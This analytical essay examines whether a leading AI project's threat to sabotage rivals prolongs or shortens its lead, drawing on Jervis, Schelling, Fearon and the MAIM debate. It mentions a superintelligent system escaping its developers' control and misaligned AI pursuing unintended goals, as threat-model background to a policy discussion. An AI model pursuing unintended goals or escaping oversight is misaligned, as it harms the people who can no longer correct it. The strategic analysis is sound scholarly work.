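# How a leading AI project's preemptive posture affects its rivals and its own lead

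## The security dilemma and what a preemptive posture is

In the competition over artificial intelligence (AI), a preemptive posture is the leader's declared or visible readiness to suppress rival projects before they catch up. The leader may be a state or a company. The question is whether a leader that adopts this posture keeps its lead longer or loses it sooner. A lead is measured in time. If one project would reach a given AI capability in January and its nearest follower would reach it in October, the lead is nine months.

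Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the two countries. In the absence of such an agreement, proposals have included Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 scheme in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, and a 2026 call for Washington to plan for intervention against China's AI. Supporters expect such threats to hold rivals back, while critics expect rivals to hide their work, scatter their facilities and speed up. The critics' reasoning comes from an older idea in international relations.

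### The security dilemma

John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to protect itself. Even if no group wants war, the others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry.

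*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains when the dilemma is severe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but states mostly lack such options. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that strong could also raid German coasts, cut off German trade and isolate German colonies, whatever the British intended.

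The strongest driver, in Jervis's account, is the harm a state would suffer if it held back and the other side did not. A state can wait for clear evidence if it can absorb a bad surprise, but otherwise it will act on the first ambiguous sign. Jervis cites the American dispute over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets built the bomb first. People who expect the first very powerful AI system to settle the contest for good are in the same position as the advocates.

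Two conditions determine how severe the dilemma becomes. The first is whether attack is easier than defense, which Jervis splits into a question about budgets and a question about crises. The budget question is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If the figure were fifty cents, for example, a rival's extra dollar would prompt fifty cents of spending in response, then twenty-five, and the race would die out after two dollars in all. If it were a dollar fifty, each response would be larger than the last and the race would have no natural end. The crisis question is whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of a book by the economist Thomas Schelling, illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each will probably die if the other shoots first, so each has to shoot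 if he merely suspects that the other is about to, or that the other suspects the same of him.

The other condition is whether defensive steps look different from offensive ones. A line of forts cannot occupy a neighbor's land, so a state that relies on forts suggests that its aims are defensive. If it starts buying heavy mobile artillery, its neighbors have warning that it may attack. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

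| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive steps look alike | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises turn into wars | The dilemma persists, but states may still find compatible ways to be safe |
| Offensive and defensive steps look different | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

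AI does badly on the second condition. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018), an early application of the theory, pointed out that AI is an enabling technology, used in tanks, submarines, command centers and supply systems, and that commercial firms develop most of it. Nobody could be sure how a rival would use it or how powerful it would become. An observer can therefore learn little about an owner's purposes from the presence of a large data center.

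The first condition depends on how the cost of damaging an AI project compares with the cost of protecting one. Jervis observes that a state has to use highly vulnerable weapons before an enemy destroys them. The owner of an AI project housed in a few exposed buildings has a similar reason to act quickly in a crisis. A follower's hardening (making its sites and networks more difficult to damage or penetrate) can therefore be good for both sides. Some American analysts made this argument about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Jervis acknowledges that a better-protected rival is also harder to coerce.

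The ability to suppress other people's projects is also hard to present as protective. Jervis considers weapons that depend on surprise almost always offensive, and sabotage depends on surprise. He makes an exception for nuclear retaliation against cities, which he counts as defensive because a state could credibly threaten it only in response to an attack on itself or its closest allies. Suppressing a rival because it has made progress in a laboratory does not fit that exception.

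### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis had already set out two opposed accounts of how rivalries go wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on the book, summarizes them. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another to improve its behavior, but the target becomes angry or frightened and behaves worse. The first state decides that it was too mild and punishes harder. In the deterrence model, one state mistakenly makes a concession, and the other takes it as weakness and demands more. When the conceding state finally sets a limit, the other does not believe it and goes too far.

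The spiral and deterrence models assume different kinds of rival. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article by Charles Glaser, describes the spiral as occurring among states that seek only security. The deterrence model assumes a rival whose aims go beyond those it admits. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organization, takes the latter view of China, attributing "revisionist intentions" to Beijing, meaning a wish to overturn the existing order. It also criticizes Washington's 2025 AI plan for lacking geopolitical perspective.

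Knowing whether a rival is an aggressor does not fully settle how to respond to it. According to the handout, threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it is only testing whether anyone has noticed. A state that sincerely believes its demands are fair may react to firmness as if it were under attack. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, and riskier still when they increase its power to take more. Advanced computing chips would increase that power, which is a fair point in favor of deterrence.

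Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts fed by misperception and separately treats "tragic" spirals, which arise from real competition for security. The distinction matters for AI because a follower that concludes from a preemptive posture that the leader may wreck its project is right, so clearer communication would not calm it.

A leading project also cannot easily tell from a rival's conduct which model applies. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty that any country claiming to be the treaty's target should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, objecting to the treaty proved bad intent. A leader in AI could read a follower's secrecy the same way, although a frightened follower and an ambitious one would both be secretive. The opposite error, mistaking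 an aggressive rival for a defensive one, has had worse results. British governments of the 1930s, wary of provoking Germany needlessly, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

### Preemption and prevention

The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" to mean striking first against many kinds of threats, including distant ones. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, restores an older distinction between preemption and prevention. Preemption is attacking an enemy that seems about to attack, in order to strike first instead of second. Prevention is attacking because of a more distant danger, in order to fight sooner instead of later, usually because the balance of strength is shifting against the attacker. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of preemption, and nearly the only clear one in a century. Israel's 1981 raid on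 Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility and the 2003 invasion of Iraq were preventive. International law generally accepts true preemption as self-defense and rejects prevention.

The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon, objects that the distinction between preemptive and preventive attack rests more on moral preference than on analysis. RAND partly agrees, placing both kinds of attack on a single continuum and granting that some cases have features of both. At Osirak, for example, the danger was years away, but the chance to remove it was about to disappear.

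Most of what a leading AI project might do to a follower would be prevention in this sense, since the follower is catching up and has no attack under way. Writers on AI mostly call it "preemptive" anyway, and they don't always mean the same thing by the word. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies it to a state rushing out its own unfinished AI system before its rival can deploy one.

The classification matters in practice because prevention rests on forecasts. German leaders in 1914 believed that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, which made war that year look better than war a few years later. RAND notes that they overestimated how fast Russia was developing. A leading AI project that decides to suppress a follower has to make a similar forecast about a technology whose progress is harder to predict than that of railways and steel.

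### Means, declaration and action

"Posture" covers having the means to suppress a rival, declaring an intention to use them, and using them. These can occur separately, and rivals may react differently to each.

Capabilities can frighten a rival even if their owner says nothing, as the British navy did. A declaration adds information about intent, though it may be a bluff, and allies and neutrals hear it as well as the rival. Rice, O'Hanlon and Steinberg (2002) argued that the Bush administration had made it harder to win international support for its Iraq policy by tying that policy to a general doctrine of preemption. Brookings' *Doctrine Not Radical* found the idea of preemption neither very new nor very objectionable, but asked whether it was smart to make it a formal doctrine.

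RAND expected that a declared doctrine would intimidate weaker states relatively easily, but that larger or more powerful states would be better able to develop the forbidden weapons in forms that are harder to attack. This is discouraging for a leader in AI, because a rival close enough to be worth threatening is likely to be one of the stronger ones.

Preemptive action, unlike having the means for it or declaring a willingness to take it, destroys something and so directly delays the rival. It also removes any doubt about whether the leader is willing to act. Evidence about bombed facilities is therefore an uncertain guide to the effects of a declaration alone, and vice versa.

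### Threats and assurances

Whether a threat restrains a rival depends partly on what happens to the rival if it obeys. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that "any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances", because the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes "and if you stop I won't". An enemy who expects an attack in any case has no reason to hold back, and Schelling concluded that such an enemy will do the unwanted thing all the more quickly.

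Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting something, from what he called compellence, which aims to make someone act. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and the assurance that comes with it becomes more credible each day that the rival stays put and nobody shoots. A compellent threat needs a deadline and a definition of enough, since "go back," unlike "stop where you are," leaves open how far. It also requires a promise that one concession will not lead to a demand for another, which is hard to demonstrate in advance.

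Warning followers against a defined step that none has yet taken would be deterrence. But followers are already training AI systems, so demanding that they halt or slow down is compellence, which raises difficulties such as deciding what level of capability counts as compliance and who checks. A follower that stops while the leader carries on also grows relatively weaker every month, and must trust the leader not to exploit the difference later. Schelling's examples mostly lack this problem. Political scientists call it a commitment problem, because the side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Jervis makes the underlying point that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves.

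### The claim in four links

The argument that a preemptive posture backfires is a chain of separate claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Jervis advised people who disagree about an adversary to ask what behavior by the adversary would test their views (quoted in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a collection of study notes on strategy). The same question is well suited to testing these claims.

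A preemptive posture can set off a security dilemma only if the rival sees it as a threat to itself. Evidence would rule this out if it showed that the rival's leaders privately dismissed the posture as a bluff, barely noticed it, or feared the leading project just as much before it adopted the posture. The leading project's own sense of how threatening it looks is weak evidence because, as Jervis notes, states tend to underestimate how menacing they look to others.

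The next step in the argument is that the rival responds to the threat with secrecy, dispersal (spreading people, chips and data over many sites), hardening or greater speed. This would be false if threatened rivals typically slowed down, gave up or bargained. It would also be false if profit or prestige would lead them to hide and hurry just as much without any threat.

A preemptive posture changes the lead by *d* − *a* − *c*, where *d* is the time the follower loses because of the posture, *a* is the time the follower gains through extra money and urgency, and *c* is the time the leader loses by diverting effort to suppression and to guarding against retaliation. The lead therefore shrinks only if *a* + *c* is greater than *d*. Secrecy, dispersal and hardening belong largely in *d*, because they are expensive and slow the follower down even as they protect it from later attack. A rival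 may therefore respond just as the theory predicts and still fall further behind. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes the critics' general case that a bid for decisive advantage can look profitable in isolation but become a losing bet once rivals react. Disproving the link between a preemptive posture and a shrinking lead would take cases in which the delay clearly outweighed the acceleration.

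The last link is the claim that threatened followers cut testing and other precautions, which raises the risk of misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Lowy Institute describes an extreme form of this, a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each fears even more that the other will get it first. The claim is wrong if threatened developers take as much care as comparable developers that are not threatened, or if those that cut corners would have done so anyway. It does not depend on whether the lead grows or shrinks, because a leader could gain a year on its rival and the rival could still build a more dangerous system than it otherwise would have.

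## The argument over threatening to sabotage rival AI projects

The most detailed case for threatening rival AI projects is *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. They modeled Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either side would have led to the attacker's own destruction.

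### The case for MAIM

MAIM is meant for a world approaching superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state close to building it might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. If the state kept control, it could develop weapons faster than anybody else and might gain a "strategic monopoly", enough power to disarm even nuclear rivals, for example by finding all their missile submarines. Other states have reason to fear both outcomes, so Hendrycks and his co-authors expect them to damage the project before it is finished.

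Even a short lead could provoke this fear. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. If progress became very fast, a lead of a few months might mean an enormous difference in capability.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage deters because attacking an AI project is easier than protecting one. A hostile state could start with espionage and escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes. Burying a large data center would offer some protection, but construction would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere before the site opened. A government seeking dominance should therefore expect to lose its project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the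 AI powers are already in this position and need only recognize it. They expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence while states work out how to verify each other's restraint.

Their proposals for keeping the stalemate calm draw on the Cold War. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. AI powers would similarly agree not to harden their data centers. They would tell each other in advance how they might escalate, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centers far from cities to spare civilians if a strike came. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a site that only runs consumer services. AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, which would protect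 commercial and military secrets. Controls on chip smuggling would keep dangerous AI away from groups that deterrence might not restrain.

### If only the leader threatens

Under MAIM, rival states each threaten to sabotage any other state that bids for dominance in AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote partly to warn Washington, because a US congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. They argue that satellites would easily spot such a project's facility, that it would be vulnerable to attack, and that China would not wait for the result.

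A leader's preemptive posture directs the threat of sabotage only at its rivals, and MAIM's own proponents sometimes lean toward this one-sided approach. Their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and urges the United States to make its position on rivals' destabilizing projects clear. It also warns that other states would not stand by if an American monopoly were imminent.

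Under mutual MAIM, a state that holds back gets its rival's restraint in return. If only the leader threatens, a follower that complies leaves the leader free to build superintelligence alone, which, according to the case for MAIM, no major power would accept. The threat then lacks the assurance that Schelling thought every coercive threat needs. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly counts trying to slow competitors down as part of racing, but exempts MAIM because it slows both sides. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain.) A leader that suppresses its rivals and carries on building is racing by the paper's definition.

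The moral defense of MAIM is also weaker when the leader makes the threat. A RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), called the threat "unilateral and coercive". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the main reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defense to preserve a balance of power. A leader could make the same argument if a follower were about to leap past it, but not if it threatened followers merely to stay ahead, because it would then be defending an imbalance of power.

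### How much a rival has to fear

MAIM assumes that a state without superintelligence would be at the mercy of a state that had it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the gap between the leading states will become large enough for that. When they wrote in 2025, China was about six months behind the United States, and American progress was steady enough to follow. China could also steal a finished American model. And a country can protect its nuclear forces without leading in AI.

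The political scientist James Fearon makes the nuclear argument at more length in a collection of expert papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming first strike would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because nobody can rehearse one. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off any network. Even a state with a huge economic and military advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

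Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the six-month gap is a poor guide, because a recursion could multiply a small lead before anyone caught up. The leading AI companies are planning for automated research, and no government can base its security on the hope that they are wrong. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, accepted that the gap between states matters more than the absolute level of AI, and added that stealing a threatening project's model is one way to respond, since it narrows the gap. Only a follower has that option, because a leader gains nothing from stealing an inferior model and would have to sabotage the rival's project instead.

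This is a factual dispute, but much of the evidence does not exist yet. Governments' beliefs are easier to investigate and may matter more. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, observes that fear of a disarming strike could lead to preventive action even if such a strike were technically impossible. The case for MAIM also depends more on these beliefs than the case against it does, because MAIM restrains only states that think superintelligence could be decisive. A government that regards AI as an ordinary industry would still resent a threat to wreck its data centers, and might respond by protecting them.

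### Whether sabotage would deter

Rehman and his co-authors considered the threat hard to believe. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their point that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the target can make threats of its own. The 2018 US nuclear review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese government planning to sabotage American AI would have to consider that risk.

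Wildeford and Delaney also list features of nuclear deterrence that AI lacks, including certainty about who attacked and confidence that the victim can strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM shouldn't be judged by these features, because MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM states act before a rival's project succeeds, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear program. The prospect of sabotage can discourage a developer even if it never learns who was responsible.

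That is a good answer on retaliation but only a partial one on attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited attacks to communicate that a developer has crossed a line. The victim won't get that message if an anonymous attack looks like a technical fault, but if the attack clearly comes from a rival, the victim knows whom to retaliate against.

Sabotage may also do too little damage to deter a rival. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that developers could usually restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and that an attack on equipment would probably miss much of it. Delay alone would not deter a state that hoped for permanent security or feared permanent subjugation. The attacker would have to threaten broader punishment, which carries a greater danger of war. MIRI acknowledges that the likely loss of a huge investment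 might deter cautious leaders.

Rehman and his co-authors also argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. How strongly this applies depends on whether the threat is mutual. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finishing the project is worth 100 to a follower, losing it to sabotage is worth 0, and sabotage succeeds four times in five. Trying is then worth 20 on average. If the leader would hold back in return, and the follower values that at 30, the follower should comply. But if the leader will carry on regardless, complying is worth 0 and the follower should try. To deter it, the leader would have to add a punishment worth more than 25, since at 25 trying is worth (0.2 × 100) − (0.8 × 25) = 0. The wasted cost of a failed project would lower that figure, but a one-sided threat would still have to be harsher than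 a mutual one to get the same restraint.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is useful even against a rival determined to race. Sabotage tied to the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, would steer the rival toward safer ones. The rival would also have to spend money and effort on protecting its project that could have gone into research. If it hardened the project and refused all negotiation despite repeated warnings, other states would have clear evidence of hostile intent.

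The point about cost favors the leader, because protection adds to *d*, the follower's delay. The point about intent is much weaker, because a frightened state would harden its project too. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its own AI infrastructure as a defensive measure. Beijing could apply Hendrycks and Khoja's test to those precautions and take them as confirmation of American hostility. Acheson made the same mistake when he treated objections to NATO as a sign of guilt.

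### Where to draw the line

A deterrent threat needs to give some idea of what would trigger an attack. Rehman and his co-authors saw no obvious threshold in AI development that would justify an attack. The main threshold suggested by proponents is a recursion, in which many AI systems do AI research autonomously.

MIRI objects that this line comes too late. Once a developer has AI capable of running a recursion, a rival may have very little time to notice and respond. Before that point, AI systems take over the research gradually, and no single step looks important enough to attack. A developer also can't easily stay away from the line while making progress elsewhere, because a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too. After training, developers can add abilities that they had not foreseen.

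Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no adversary has tested where that line is. Delaney similarly argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia does not know exactly which incursion into NATO airspace would get an aircraft shot down, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

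These examples show that a threat can work without a published limit. But everyone would know if a power grid failed or a jet crossed a border, and they would be unsure only about the response. With AI, a government may not know whether the forbidden event has happened. The follower may not know either, in which case it cannot tell how to stay safe.

MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Both are easier to monitor, but limiting them would delay some benefits of AI. An early limit is a greater problem for a leader threatening followers, because the followers may already have passed it. The threat would then be compellence rather than deterrence, and the leader would have to explain why its own larger data centers were acceptable.

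### The observability problem

A threat based on a rival's progress requires a way to measure that progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will often measure it badly. They can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which are hard to see from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less than leading American systems, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

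A state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act in time. Sudden progress would leave less time to check, and there are many laboratories to monitor, with at least a dozen developing advanced models in the United States alone. Espionage helps, but an agent who can report on a rival's progress can also steal its research, so the target has good reason to treat all spying as hostile.

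A threat makes this worse by giving the target a reason to conceal its progress. AI Frontiers points out that a state that expects sabotage when it gets close to superintelligence will want to look further away than it is. False reports understating China's progress would be rational from Beijing's point of view. If Washington discovered the deception, it would trust reassuring evidence less in future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a state that knows its rival is hiding something may wrongly conclude that a particular data center is training the most advanced system yet, and consider firing missiles at it.

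Hendrycks and his co-authors would rely on inspections to break this cycle, and they expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers the argument circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to attack when its rival crosses a line unless it can tell whether the rival has crossed it. That requires inspections, which the state is supposed to obtain by making the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can already see, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that would be a wider and more dangerous form of blackmail.

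Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. In their view, deterrence can begin with the espionage and sabotage that states are capable of today, and the resulting pressure gives states a reason to develop verification sooner than they otherwise would. They find early research on checking the location of chips and inspecting data centers promising.

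AI developers would keep secrets anyway, but a threat of sabotage gives them another reason to, because they then have to protect their buildings as well as their research. A threatened developer may not see inspections as a solution, since an attacker could use an inspector's report to choose targets. Mutual inspection offsets this risk by exposing both sides equally. A follower lacks that protection if it opens its sites to a leader whose own sites stay closed, so a one-sided posture is likely to lead to more secrecy than the MAIM proposal would.

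### Whether the threat creates the danger

Rehman and his co-authors thought MAIM's worst feature was its instability. If neither side could tell when the other's project had become dangerous, each would watch the other obsessively and might attack because of a misunderstanding. They called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The threat of attack might also speed up AI development, because a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could perhaps prevent the attack. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when nuclear peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike could not succeed. Under MAIM, striking first is the ordinary means of enforcement.

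Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. Without cooperation, they argue, rational states would be tempted to attack early, and might attack by mistake, even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country such as Russia, with little advanced AI of its own, might even prefer outright war if it could neither disrupt nor steal the leading models. They think agreed steps of escalation, inspections and talks about red lines would bring some order to a conflict that is coming anyway.

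Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that MAIM is coming. Governments currently treat training AI models as legitimate and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable, and MAIM would require that to change. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The two sides make different assumptions about how alarmed governments will become. Mazarr sees no sign that either Washington or Beijing expects a sudden and decisive shift in power. American officials think they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. If he is right, governments feel little urge to sabotage rival projects, so MAIM would have little to regulate, and announcing the threat could create that urge.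 If governments are bound to become alarmed, rules agreed in advance look much more attractive. Mazarr's alternative, mutual restraint combined with resilience, assumes gradual competition. If a leader announced that it was ready to attack but offered no talks or inspections, it would be making MAIM's threat without the measures that MAIM's proponents rely on for stability.

### The self-fulfilling race

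Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state can cause the race it fears. Many supporters of racing believe that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. In the usual version of this argument, two states each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because being first may not bring dominance.

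| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, because in the table racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. A government with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. The paper's case therefore also depends on its claim that cooperation brings benefits of its own. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, for example, holding back would be the better choice as long as the rival was less than 50% likely to race. The paper puts little weight on the exact numbers, but the example shows how anything that makes a follower more certain that the leader is racing can lead it to race as well.

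In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no full race to AGI under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. The US-China race that Ferguson described a year later may have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, or it may have been coming anyway. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, still maintain that mutual restraint on advanced AI is the rational choice for each country.

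A preemptive posture suggests that the leader considers AI important enough to fight over, so it could change a follower's beliefs more than racing does. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. An American threat to attack Chinese data centers would be a strong hint that they were wrong. Whether the threat would persuade them is unknown, and some might dismiss it as a bluff or ordinary commercial hostility.

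Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence might be worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed imminent, since even a temporary delay would give safety research more time. But they expect it to slow AI rather than stop it, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make the largest data centers unnecessary. They also worry that if projects became secure against hacking and covert sabotage, only missiles would be left to enforce the threat.

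### Facts and assumptions

Delaney breaks MAIM into three premises and gives a personal probability estimate for each. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). The second is that China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%). The third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). Multiplying the three gives roughly a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen.

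Because the second premise already includes the delay, the same figures imply a 42% chance that the United States loses at least six months. That includes a 17% chance that it doesn't back down, in which case it would lose time and face a greater danger of war without the negotiated slowdown that MAIM is supposed to produce. These figures are one researcher's judgments, and Delaney notes that the premises affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

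Some of the disagreement is about facts that governments could investigate now, such as how well they can follow a rival's progress, how long sabotage would delay a project and what Chinese leaders believe about AI. Other factual questions can't be fully answered beforehand, including how quickly a recursion would run and whether it would overcome nuclear deterrence. The dispute over whether states would attack each other's projects without MAIM rests mostly on assumptions about how states behave.

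Whether governments should want MAIM also depends on values. Delaney points out that people can disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be and how good a future shared with China would be. They also disagree about how likely developers are to solve misalignment without a long pause. Someone who thinks a long pause is essential may accept a risk of military escalation that would be unacceptable to someone who thinks misalignment is manageable without one.

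Delaney says that similar reasoning applies if the United States, as the leader, threatens China, but the premises are then harder to defend. The United States would have to fear that China was about to overtake it, which is less plausible while the American lead holds. China would also have to back down even though the United States might keep building.

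## What game-theory models predict, with a worked calculation

A game-theory model specifies the players, the moves open to each and the value of every outcome. Its solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Political scientists have modeled how states respond when a rival is catching up, and AI researchers have modeled how competing developers trade safety for speed. Some of their results conflict, usually because their assumptions differ.

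### The commitment problem

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states fight. War is wasteful, so some peaceful division should always suit both sides better. Suppose one state has a 70% chance of winning a war over territory worth 100, and the war would cost each side 10. The first state can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting and its opponent 30 − 10 = 20, so both do better with any settlement that gives the first state between 60 and 80. Fearon found two reasons rational governments might still miss such a settlement. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to bluff about it. Or they may agree on all the facts but have no way to bind themselves to the settlement, which is the commitment problem.

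In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state proposes how to divide some benefit in each period, and a declining state accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war settles the matter for good. The rising state's chance of winning is *p*₁ in the first period and a higher *p*₂ ever after. The declining state attacks immediately if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *c* is its cost of fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to next period's benefits relative to this period's.

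Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that the follower in an AI race is the rising state and that its chance of winning a war will rise from 30% this year to 60% next year. Each period is a year, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and war reduces the leader's payoff by 2, twice the yearly value of everything in dispute. Attacking now is worth 5 to the leader. Waiting is worth at most 2.8, even if the follower concedes everything in the first year, because from the second year on it can demand 80%. A permanent division of 70% to the leader and 30% to the follower would be worth 7 to the leader, and the follower would also prefer it to war. But the follower cannot credibly offer this division, because both sides know that it will be able to demand more next year.

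The leader in this example fears the terms it would have to accept once the follower was stronger, though it doesn't expect the follower to attack. Better information about motives would reduce tension in the spiral model, but it would change nothing here because neither side misunderstands the other.

Powell (2006) traced the commitment problems that Fearon described to a single cause, large and rapid shifts in power. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects AI to cause such a shift, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. This argument depends on how much damage the leader would suffer from fighting. If war did 6 units of damage to the leader in the example instead of 2, the leader would never gain by attacking, however quickly the follower rose. A nuclear war would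 do far more damage. In a recent essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. His doubts weaken the case for expecting an open attack, but they have less bearing on covert sabotage, which would do the leader less harm.

The same model offers some support for a preemptive posture. A rising state that expects an attack can have an incentive to limit its new strength or hand some of it over. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory would sometimes let its rivals make gains too, which left them less reason to attack it. Similarly, a follower in AI might accept a cap on its computing power if it could prove it was complying and believed the leader would then leave it alone.

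Preemption in the strict sense involves a different commitment problem. Suppose a state's chance of winning is *p*f if it strikes first and *p*s if it strikes second. If *p*f − *p*s exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division is stable, because at least one side does better by attacking. Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes war on its own. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought the advantage mattered mainly because it leaves fewer settlements both sides would keep, which makes every other dispute more dangerous.

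A leader may do better by applying pressure without threatening to attack. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure whether a rising state is friendly. If the declining state applies limited containment, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions and the declining state has less reason to attack. Restricting a follower's chip supply is closer to limited containment than threatening its data centers is.

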